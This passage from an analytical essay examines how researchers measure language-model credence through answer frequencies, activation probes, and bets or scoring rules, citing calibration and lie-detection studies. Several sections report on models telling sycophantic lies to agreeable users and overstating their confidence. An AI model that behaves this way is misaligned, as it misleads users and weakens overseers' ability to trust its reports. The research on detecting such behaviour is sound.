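Evaluators can avoid listing the versions by drawing samples and sorting them by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question at T = 1 and, for most kinds of question, had another language model sort them, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one answer. The share of samples with meaning k is an estimate of

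π(k) = Σ p(z),

where the sum runs over every possible response z with that meaning. This is the additive principle applied to whole answers. At this point the two readouts have different practical strengths: token probabilities are exact for short replies from a fixed list, while sampling copes with free text.

An answer's frequency depends on the rule for grouping samples. Yona and colleagues count every sample that does not contradict the original answer, so "August 4, 1961" counts toward "1961" as a date of birth. A stricter rule counts only equivalent answers. If a model answers "1961" five times, "August 4, 1961" three times and "1962" twice, the frequency of "1961" is 0.8 under the looser rule and 0.5 under the stricter one. The looser rule seems right here, because anyone who believes a person was born on August 4, 1961 also believes he was born in 1961.

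The question must also have only one right answer. A model asked to name a planet might output "Mars" in only a fifth of the samples even if it has full credence that Mars is a planet. Yona and colleagues left out ambiguous questions for this reason.

Many researchers summarise the grouped samples by their semantic entropy,

H = −Σ π(k) ln π(k),

where the sum runs over the different meanings. It is zero if all samples agree and grows as they spread out. Ten samples that split seven to three have a semantic entropy of 0.61. If the three minority answers all differ from one another, it is 0.94, though the leading answer has a frequency of 0.7 in both cases. Semantic entropy therefore describes doubt about the question as a whole. It can't be compared directly with a stated confidence in one answer, for which the evaluator needs the frequency of that answer.

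Answer frequencies estimated from small samples are noisy. The standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the true frequency of an answer and n is the number of samples. For ten samples and a true frequency of 0.7, it is about 0.14. In about 15% of ten-sample batches, the model will give that answer nine or ten times, and an evaluator might then conclude that a stated confidence of 70% was too low.

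Noise also makes honest models look worse on average. Faithfulness scores use absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a model states 0.7 and its true frequency is 0.7, the average measured gap is 0.11 with ten samples and 0.08 with twenty. More samples reduce this error, but they don't help interpret the true frequency.

### Why a frequency might track anything

Keeling and Street leave open whether there is an explanation of why answer frequencies should carry information about credences. Nakkiran and colleagues supply part of one, at least for base models, which have only been through pretraining. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. A base model might, for example, give its most common answer 70% of the time on each of a batch of questions, when that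 answer is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making its most common answer less probable on all such questions. If this correction is easy to learn, pretraining should already have produced it.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's answer frequencies are perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this type would lower its loss. They conjecture, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds the easy corrections. To make such a correction, a model must have information about how its answers would be distributed before it writes the first word. They tested this on Qwen2.5 base models by training a small add-on to predict the distribution from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the answer frequencies also tended to be well calibrated.

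They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. When these models wrote out their reasoning first, their answer frequencies on mathematics problems understated their accuracy. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. This fits the explanation, because a model can't predict which answer it will reach before it has worked out the problem.

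A model's advance estimate of its own answers resembles a credence in that it exists before the model answers and influences what the model says. But it is an estimate of what the model will say, and the proof doesn't require the model to represent which answer is true. Good calibration doesn't show that the model represents this either.

Reasoning can also make token probabilities and answer frequencies diverge. Once a model has written out an argument for an answer, that answer may be almost the only possible next token. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises experiments by Bahuguna on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model favoured its answer as strongly in samples that disagreed with the majority as in the rest. The median margin was 20.52 on a natural-logarithm scale, or odds of roughly 800 million to one. So the token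 probability in each run can be close to 1 even when the runs give different answers. The token probability is then the more relevant readout for the credence of a single instance.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

The good calibration of base models often disappears in post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model: the base model, one trained further on example answers, and one that was then also trained with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers that raters prefer. The last was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two did better. Their explanation predicts this pattern, because training on example answers still uses cross-entropy loss and preference training does not.

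Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar decline in the calibration of answer-letter probabilities on MMLU. Averaged over their six models, ECE rose from 0.06 for the base versions to 0.19 for the post-trained versions, and to 0.22 for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. Accuracy improved by about five percentage points over the same steps. The calibration of P(True) also worsened, and its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.65 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest has 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in current commercial systems.

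Earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggests two causes. The reward models that score answers during post-training often give higher scores to confident wording, whether or not the answer is right. Optimising for human preferences can also concentrate a model's probability on one answer, leaving too little for others that might be correct.

Neither cause shows whether the model's credences have changed. Post-training may make the model surer of its answers, in which case the token probabilities still measure its credences, but the credences have become worse, which counts as credence error. Or it may leave the credences alone and change how the model turns them into words, which would make the token probabilities a bad measure of them.

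Measuring base models instead doesn't avoid the problem if Hofweber and colleagues are right that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs. They argue that a belief must have truth as its standard, whereas such a model's internal states are correct or defective only in how well they help to predict the text. On their view, training for truthfulness can give a model's states the standard of truth. The models with the best-calibrated probabilities would then mostly have no credences to measure, and post-training has altered the probabilities of the models that may have them.

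### The best-guess objection

A person who is 70% sure that the answer to a question is A and 30% sure that it is B will say A if asked for one answer, because it is her best guess. If she is asked a hundred times and forgets each exchange before the next, she will say A every time, though her credence in A stays at 0.7. On this objection, answer frequency measures a policy for choosing answers. It matches her credence only if she follows the odd policy of giving each answer with a probability equal to her credence in it.

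Whether a language model follows that policy depends on its training. Let q be the frequency with which it answers A when the chance that A is right is 0.7. If training gives one point for each right answer, the expected score is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. Under cross-entropy loss, where A is the continuation in 70% of cases, the expected loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

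which is lowest at q = 0.7. Pretraining thus favours the policy on which frequency matches probability, and training on rewards for right answers favours the best guess. The loss of calibration after post-training is what one would expect if models moved from the first policy towards the second. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also cites work by Saha and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduces the variety of a model's candidate answers in meaning and not just in style.

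The same objection applies to token probabilities. If a model with a credence of 0.7 has to say whether its answer is true, its best reply is "true" every time, and following this policy will give it a P(True) close to 1. The Minimal Assent Connection has the same weakness, since "yes" is the best one-word reply to any claim that is more likely true than not. Agreement between P(True) and answer frequency is weak evidence that either measures credence, because the same policy could push both to 1.

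An evaluator who treats answer frequency as credence can misjudge a model's honesty. If a model has a credence of 0.7 in its best guess, always gives that answer and states 70% confidence, its statement is honest. But its answer frequency is 1, so the evaluator will report that it understated its confidence by 0.3. If the model states 100% instead, it overstates its confidence by 0.3, but the evaluator will find no discrepancy.

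The objection applies mainly to high frequencies, since a frequency of 1.0 is compatible with any credence that makes the answer the model's favourite. A frequency of 0.5 on a direct question is more informative. A model that always gave its best guess would vary its answer only if two answers were nearly tied, so the variation suggests either a near tie or a policy of varying answers to reflect doubt. If the model reasons before answering, though, the variation may only mean that it reasoned differently in separate runs.

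An evaluator could test which policy a model follows by asking it about events with known chances. If a ball is drawn at random from an urn holding seven yellow balls and three purple ones, a model that gives its best guess will always predict yellow, while one whose answers match the chances will predict yellow in about 70% of samples. This would show the model's policy for urns, though not necessarily for other questions.

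### Errors that a model repeats

Models also repeat some false answers in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that agrees in meaning with all 15 further samples. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, these errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger, and semantic entropy identifies them with an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.88 for other errors.

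The low AUROC follows almost directly from the definition. When all samples agree, semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so no right answer can have a lower one. The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.5 if the entropy comes from the same samples. The frequency of such errors is more informative. In experiments by Ding (2026), which *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also describes, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed.

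This is a strong reason not to treat agreement as a sign of truth, but it doesn't count against answer frequency as a measure of credence. People hold some misconceptions with great confidence, and a good measure of their credence in those misconceptions would be near 1. If a model sincerely believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, a frequency of 1.0 correctly measures its credence, even though the belief is false.

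The same frequency could also come from a model that slightly favours Sydney over Canberra and always gives its best guess, or from one that repeats what people often write, regardless of which city is the capital. If the model says it is 99% sure, it is honest if its credence is about that high, but exaggerates if it only slightly favours Sydney. If it is repeating what people write, it may have no credence to report. Drawing more samples won't tell these cases apart, because every sample will say "Sydney".

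## Can a probe on the model's activations read its credence?

A model that always answers "Sydney" may be convinced or guessing, and drawing more samples won't show which. Its activations may differ between the two cases, and researchers train probes to find such differences.

### From activations to a probability

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for true statements. She collects a few thousand statements that she can label as true (1) or false (0) and gives them to the model one at a time. At one layer, she records the activations at the last token, because that position can draw on all the text before it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the total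 into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w · h + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score z of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −1 gives 0.27. The language model stays fixed during training. Only w and b change, to reduce the cross-entropy loss

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is the label. An output of 0.88 costs 0.13 if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false. As in pretraining, the loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, so the probe should learn to output 0.7 if 70% of the statements with similar activations are true. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that she left out of the training.

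The weights define a direction in activation space, and statements further along it get higher scores. Doubling w and b would turn an output of 0.88 into 0.98 without changing the order of any two statements. Training sets both the direction and the scale to fit the labels, so the model need not contain anything that corresponds to 0.88.

### Three training targets

A researcher who trains a probe on the model's own answers, rather than on statements she has written, can label each answer by whether it is right, what share of further samples agree with it, or what confidence the model states. Whichever label she uses, the loss is lowest when the probe outputs the average label among cases with similar activations.

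Imagine a batch of questions on which a model has a credence of 0.9, gives the same answer in every sample, states 0.8 and is right 60% of the time. If the activations don't distinguish between questions within the batch, the three probes will give these readings:

| Training label | What the probe learns to predict | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | Success rate | 0.6 |
| Share of further samples that agree | Answer frequency | 1.0 |
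| Confidence the model states | Stated confidence | 0.8 |

A researcher can't train a probe on the model's credence directly, because she would already need to know the credence to label the training data.

A probe for sample agreement shares the weaknesses of answer frequency, such as its dependence on sampling temperature. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, sampled answers from a forecasting model at ten temperatures. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the average share of samples giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Stated confidence stayed near 50%, and accuracy stayed near 37% until it dropped slightly at the top of the range. Temperature only takes effect after the last layer, so the activations on the question are identical at every setting. A probe trained on these activations would learn to output about 0.66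 on average if the samples came from the lowest temperature, and about 0.30 if they came from the highest.

A probe trained to predict stated confidence can show how early the model determines the number it will state. Like the stated number itself, the probe can't show whether that number misreports the model's credence.

Researchers who want to measure a model's confidence often train a probe to predict whether the model's answers are correct. Such a probe may use information that is in the activations but not reflected in the model's credence. Suppose a model is convinced of several popular misconceptions, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. These answers are labeled 0, so training pushes the probe's output down. If the activations carry any sign that people often get a question wrong, the probe will learn to use it. An output of 0.2 would then predict the model's errors well,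 even though the model's credence would still be near 1.

Levinstein and Herrmann trace this problem to the loss, which penalises the probe, but not the language model, for bad probabilities. They also cite Harding's (2023) condition that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern can also misrepresent that property. A probe for credence must be able to show that the model is confident in something false, and training the probe on correctness works against this.

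### How the early truth probes failed

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, using OPT 6.7b, an early Meta model. The probes were small neural networks, not linear probes. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not just learned something specific to the training topics. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with the larger LLaMA 30b and a seventh set of statements, the probes correctly classified 69 to 97% of statements on the held-out topic. Accuracy was highest on the set about capitals, which overlapped with the set about cities.

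The same probes did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. They got 43 to 56% right on negated statements about companies. Adding negated scientific facts to the training data raised this only to 57 to 63%. Testing on new topics had not exposed the problem because the original datasets contained few negations.

Adding negations to the data rules out only one of the properties that a probe might track instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list others, such as being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to verify online, or being either true or asserted in textbooks. A probe that tracked any of these would have scored well on the original statements. Researchers can only label claims whose truth is settled, and for those claims, these properties nearly always coincide with truth. They differ from truth on claims such as "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour,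 unemployment will increase", which nobody can label with confidence.

Contrast-consistent search avoids labels, but its loss rules it out as a measure of credence even where it finds the truth. For a statement and its negation, with outputs p₊ and p₋, the loss is

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

If the model's credences are 0.6 and 0.4, a probe that outputs those values has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's credences are, so at best the probe shows which claims the model accepts.

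### What later work has repaired

The negation failure now has a good explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximated the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements and the other way for negated ones.

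Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P, so that is roughly the direction a probe learns if it sees no negations. Among negated statements, they differ along t_G − t_P. The difference that the probe registers there is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is the longer vector, this is negative and the probe sorts negated statements backwards, which would account for scores below chance.

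Bürger and colleagues trained probes on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, mainly using LLaMA3-8B. Their method classified 93.9% of statements on held-out topics correctly, and ordinary logistic regression reached 94.6%, so balanced training data was enough to fix the failure on this test. They also tested 104 role-play replies, some of them lies, such as an estate agent's denial of a termite problem. Their method classified 94% of these correctly, against 79% for logistic regression.

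Which of the two directions is stronger also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and the general direction for about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, when a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was tested on negated versions, it almost always ranked false ones above true ones. The two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, and the general one dominated from the middle layers on, where the probe handled negations well. The strength of the polarity direction in early layers can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their probes read layers near the end of LLaMA 30b. Truth also became readable at later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, and probes generalised less well when the model had to work out intermediate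 results.

Probes have more trouble detecting lies told to please a user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth, in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. To collect sycophantic lies, they recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular option. They counted a switch to the user's option as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected these lies barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

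When a self-described mathematician favours option A, the model may come to believe A, in which case switching its answer to A is not a lie. But a probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the kinds of data together separated the switched answers from the rest, so the activations differ in some way. Training a probe like this only partly solves the problem for honesty testing, because it requires labelled examples of each kind of lie in advance.

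*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 16 models, the direction for "is true" is not the exact opposite of the direction for "is false". A statement could therefore score low on both, so a single truth score of 0.1 from a probe may mean that the model represents the statement as false or as neither true nor false.

### A probe for forecasts

Most of these experiments use settled facts, whereas forecasting questions test credences in the middle of the scale. Sarfati and colleagues at the companies Goodfire and Eternis studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that Eternis trained further to make forecasts. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the work.

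The questions came from OpenForesight, a set of short-answer questions about news events, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing. Most prompts included five news articles. The model reasoned, gave an answer and stated a probability that the answer was right. According to the prompt, a Brier rule would determine the model's score. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the outcome.

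The researchers trained probes to predict that verdict from one response to each training question. They tried all 36 layers, seven positions from the start to the end of the reasoning, and three ways of combining activations across tokens. They chose layer 21 at the end of the reasoning and a "covariance" probe, which applies linear weights to products of activation features rather than to the activations themselves.

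On 3,020 responses to 302 test questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The two separated right from wrong responses almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above 0.5. Responses with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of about 0.75 were right only 44% of the time.

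The probe kept its advantage over stated confidence on two sets of questions from other sources. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on sports questions, and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera. On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587. But the probe's ECE on those questions was more than three times as large as on the original test set, so its calibration did not transfer fully.

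Much of the probe's gain on the original test set could come from its training labels. The probe learned how often the model succeeds from thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, whereas the researchers didn't adjust the stated confidences. They could have used the same labels to recalibrate them, for instance replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. An adjustment that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC at 0.758 and might reduce ECE as much as the probe did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the activations held information about correctness that the stated confidence lacked. The researchers also chose the probe's layer and type using results on the same 302 questions, which probably makes the probe look slightly better than it is.

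They did recalibrate stated confidence in an experiment on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidences. The recalibrated confidences had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones than the best alternative, the token probabilities of the whole response (0.929 against 0.865), which suggests that the activations held extra information about correctness.

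Probes also outperformed stated confidence on forecasts by two GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and the probe still led after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning already contained a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROCs were 0.768 and 0.669, but after similar exclusions the probe's lead was small enough to be due to chance. Calibration improved for both models, with ECE falling from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air and from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

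### Better calibration without a measure of credence

Sarfati and colleagues' results are compatible with overconfidence coming from either credence error or reporting error. They attribute it to reporting error, concluding that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

When the forecasting model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. The model may have had a credence of 0.70 and exaggerated it. Or it may have honestly reported a credence of 0.93 that did not take into account signs of likely error in its activations. A well-trained correctness probe would output about 0.70 in both cases.

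The researchers' readings from before and during the reasoning make it even less clear that the probe measures a credence in the answer. Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, roughly the same as the final probe. At that point, the model has not written an answer and all ten responses to a question share the same activations, so the reading can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. If one response names Westminster Magistrates' Court and another names a different court, both get the same number, although a credence of 0.9 in the first answer would rule out a credence of 0.9 in the second.

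Stated confidence, too, may depend largely on the question. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, its average stated confidence on each question correlated strongly with the confidence it stated after reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). So an evaluator who compared the probe with the stated number might be comparing two estimates of the question's difficulty.

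In another experiment, the researchers removed one article from a prompt or inserted a misleading one, then compared the change in the model's stated probability with the change in a probe's output. Across 1,792 cases, the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57 and were in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article noticeably changed the stated probability without detectably changing the written reasoning. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of these.

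Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector for this reason. It may well detect omissions in the written reasoning, but in these cases the stated probability did respond to the missing article. The probe's agreement with the stated number is, if anything, mild evidence that the model did not greatly misreport its confidence.

### Controls

Held-out data are a weak test of a probe unless they differ from the training data in the ways that make probes fail. Azaria and Mitchell held out topics, but the failure appeared only when the form of the sentences changed. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, it appeared when the motive for lying changed. Researchers should also choose the layer and type of probe on separate validation data, as Sarfati and colleagues did for the GLM models.

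A text-only baseline tests whether a probe's accuracy depends on the activations. The researcher trains another classifier on the same labels but gives it only the text the language model read or wrote. On factual recall, at least one such baseline has matched probes. The forecasting experiments need this control because the 8B model was right on 86 to 94% of questions when an article mentioned the correct answer and on only 26 to 33% otherwise. A classifier that detected whether the articles named a plausible candidate might therefore predict many of the model's errors from the text alone. Sarfati and colleagues ruled out the length of the reasoning as an explanation for the GLM-4.5-Air result, but they report no text-only baseline.

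Shuffling the labels guards against a different mistake, an error in the test procedure. A probe with thousands of weights can fit even random labels in its training data, so the researcher reassigns the labels at random, trains a new probe and checks that it performs at chance on unseen cases. The GLM and mathematics probes passed this check, which makes such an error less likely. But the check can't identify what the real probe has found, because a probe that had learned "true and contains no negation" would also pass.

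The remaining control tests Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. In an experiment they cite, Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's activations from the supposed "true" side to the "false" side and checked whether its probabilities for the words "True" and "False" changed to match. A direction that is easy to read can still fail such a test. Ying and colleagues found that altering activations along the truth direction that worked across all their data made the model perform slightly worse, whereas altering them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved its performance.

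A test for credence would also have to check whether the model's behavior changes by degrees. If a researcher shifts the activations so that the probe's reading falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model should hedge more. It should also stop answering under a scoring rule that makes answering worthwhile only when credence is above two thirds.

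## What do a model's bets and choices reveal about its credence?

A probe's scale comes from its training labels, so a reading of 0.7 may reflect the researcher's data rather than the model's credence. A bet's scale comes from its odds, which determine how probable a claim must be for the bet to be worth taking. Ramsey, and later the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, used this fact to define credence.

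### Betting odds and Dutch books

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 2:1 on rain tomorrow. A customer who stakes £1 wins £2 if it rains and loses her £1 if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is p, her expected gain in pounds is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is positive whenever p is above one third. A risk-neutral customer, who cares only about her expected winnings, will accept if her credence exceeds one third. Her acceptance shows nothing more precise than that, but the bookmaker can narrow the range by changing the odds, since the threshold at odds of k:1 is 1/(k + 1). If she accepts 2:1 but refuses even odds, her credence lies between one third and one half.

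De Finetti's version yields an exact number. As Cuzzolin (2021) describes it in *Uncertainty measures*, a person commits to a betting rate, and an opponent then chooses the size and direction of the bet. In effect, she names a price for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true, and the opponent decides whether she buys or sells. If she names a price above her credence, she may have to buy the ticket for more than she thinks it is worth, and if she names one below, she may have to sell it for less.

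The opponent can also combine tickets. Suppose she prices "the red horse wins" at 30p, "the blue horse wins" at 30p and "red or blue wins" at 50p. The opponent sells her the two single tickets for 60p and buys the combined ticket from her for 50p. If either horse wins, she collects £1 and pays out £1, and if neither does, no ticket pays. She loses 10p whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and de Finetti called prices coherent if they allow none. Coherent prices obey the rules of probability, so with the single tickets at 30p each, the combined ticket would have to be 60p.

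Language models often state probabilities that would allow a Dutch book. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, the probability given each possible value of another attribute, and the probability of each value. The overall probability should equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each value is, so a model can't coherently give 0.2 overall but 0.3 for men and 0.4 for women. The models typically deviated from this average much more than an ordinary statistical model trained on the true probabilities.

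Coherence doesn't require accuracy. Someone who pays up to 99p for a ticket that the earth is flat and 1p for a ticket against it is coherent and badly wrong. Coherence also doesn't guarantee a single price. Cuzzolin also describes theories of imprecise probability, in which an agent's highest buying price for a ticket can be lower than its lowest selling price. If a model bought at up to 60p and sold only at 80p or more, its bets would support a range of 0.6 to 0.8 rather than one credence. A stated confidence of 70% would fit this range, and only a figure above 80% would be a clear exaggeration.

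### What imaginary money is worth

The threshold of one third assumes that winning £2 matters twice as much to the customer as losing £1. If the two matter equally to her, she will accept only if her credence is above one half, so she could refuse a 2:1 bet with a credence of 0.45.

Offering more bets on the same claim doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 and values a pound equally whether or not the claim is true. Ben has a credence of 0.75 but values a pound only half as much if the claim is true. For a ticket at price t, Ben compares a gain of 0.75 × 0.5 × (1 − t) with a loss of 0.25 × t, and these are equal at t = 0.6. Ann stops buying at the same price, so no bet on this claim will distinguish Ann from Ben, though their credences differ by 0.15. Savage's theorem excludes cases like Ben's by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state of the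 world.

Herrmann and Levinstein noted that a model may not care about money, real or imaginary, so an experimenter can't assume that it prefers more to less. Yamin and colleagues say that it is hard to justify assuming a specific utility function for a model, and hard to give a model credible incentives in a simulation. When a user asks a model to bet, it may produce the bet that a character would make in a text about betting. Post-training may also have taught it to be cautious about gambling or medical advice. Its choices would then reflect that training as well as any credence.

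### What scoring rules can do

Experimenters often replace single bets with a scoring rule, which rewards or penalises a stated probability once the outcome is known. A rule is strictly proper if someone who wants the best expected score can get it only by stating her actual credence. The Brier score is an example. If her credence is p and she states q, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

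which is lowest at q = p. With a credence of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21 and stating 0.9 gives 0.25. A penalty equal to the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome is not proper. With the same credence, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

A proper scoring rule works like a set of bets. Suppose the experimenter draws a ticket price at random between £0 and £1, and the participant buys whenever the price is below her stated probability q. Her expected gain is pq − q²/2, which is again highest when q equals her credence p. Scoring rules therefore depend on what the participant values, just as bets do. Someone who strongly dislikes large penalties will move her answers towards 0.5 under the Brier score, and someone who doesn't care about the score has no reason to prefer any answer.

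Yamin and colleagues told models in the prompt that squared error would determine their score. This changed the probabilities stated by DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5 about as much as running the original prompt again did. Llama 4 Scout's stated probabilities typically changed by 0.22, compared with ordinary variation of 0.10. The first three models may have already been reporting their credences, or the announced score may have given them no incentive. Llama's large change shows that its stated probability depends heavily on the prompt, but not whether the probability it gave with or without the scoring rule is closer to its credence.

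A developer can make the score matter by using it as a reward in training. But training adjusts the model's parameters according to the penalties the model receives, not the ones it expects. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in answers that are right 60% of the time, it gets the best average score by stating 0.6. So the reward would favour stating a calibrated confidence even when that misreports the model's credence.

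### Bets that contradict the model's own probabilities

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' probabilities with their bets. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The researchers used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

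They measured each model's probability in two ways, by asking for a number and by reading the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100, told it the market's probability and had it bet on one side. They specified either linear utility, where the best bet is to stake everything on the underpriced side, or logarithmic utility, where the best stake is smaller. If the model's probability p is above the market's probability m, the best share of its capital to bet on "Yes" under logarithmic utility is

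(p − m) / (1 − m).

On the revenue question, the market probability of "Yes" was 0.454. A model with a credence of 0.60 should stake about $27 on "Yes", and one with a credence below 0.454 should bet on "No".

Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been, and further than bets that treated every question as a 50% chance. Choosing how much to stake takes some calculation, so Pal and colleagues also checked which side each model chose. No model chose the side its own probability favoured in more than 79% of cases, and some, including the GPT models, often chose the other side in more than half of cases.

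Poor betting skills don't explain the results for the stronger models. When the event was a fair coin toss and the market gave heads a probability of 0.25 or 0.75, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the ideal amount every time, and all the models except Gemma chose the right side. The strongest models bet correctly even though one of the worked examples in the coin-toss prompt is wrong. It gives $13.30 as the best stake on "No" for a credence of 0.15 and a market probability of 0.25, when the formula gives $40.

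Each model's choices of side were also stable across the two kinds of utility, with a correlation of around 0.85 to 0.90, so chance alone doesn't explain them. They may reflect a credence that differs from the elicited probability, or just a habit. The printed prompt for the Metaculus questions contains a single worked example, a bet on "Yes", and a model that tended to copy it would bet consistently whatever its credence.

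The comparison has other weaknesses. The models saw the market's probability only when they bet. A model that moved its estimate partway towards the market's should still choose the same side, but one that adopted the market's estimate would have no reason to prefer either. Pal and colleagues say they told the models that the market was fair, but their printed example calls it inefficient. The token probabilities also came from one-letter answers without reasoning. If a model always gives its best guess, a credence of 0.3 can produce a probability of 0.02 for "T". Against a market price of 0.1, the token probability would favour "No" while the credence favoured "Yes". The stated probabilities, which models could give after an analysis, avoid this problem, but they often conflicted with the bets too.

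Better-calibrated models did not bet noticeably more in line with their own probabilities. Pal and colleagues measured calibration on 127 other questions with known outcomes and correlated it with how closely the models' bets followed their probabilities. The rank correlations were −0.46 and −0.25 with token probabilities, and 0.25 and 0.11 with stated probabilities. With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so these figures don't establish a link in either direction.

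They also studied a choice that involves no money. After a model answered a question, they challenged the answer, for example by saying that it was incorrect, and recorded whether the model stuck to it. A model may give way because it tends to agree with users, so they tested whether it stuck more often to answers in which it had more confidence, without requiring any particular rate. They scored this relationship on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 across four sets of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

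The verdict could depend entirely on how confidence is measured. On difficult science questions, Mistral scored 0.76 when the researchers measured its confidence by answer frequency and −0.47 when they used token probability, although its choices were the same in both calculations. If those choices were evidence of Mistral's credence, they would support answer frequency on these questions but token probability on a set of short factual questions, where the scores were 0.24 for answer frequency and 0.81 for token probability.

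### A test that doesn't assume what the model wants

Pal and colleagues had to tell the models which utility function to maximise and hope that they complied. Yamin and colleagues' test avoids this by checking whether any utility function could reconcile a model's reports with its choices.

They allow for agents that don't always choose the best action. What they call a perturbed utility maximiser selects a probability for each action so as to maximise

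Σ λ(a) × EU(a) − C(λ),

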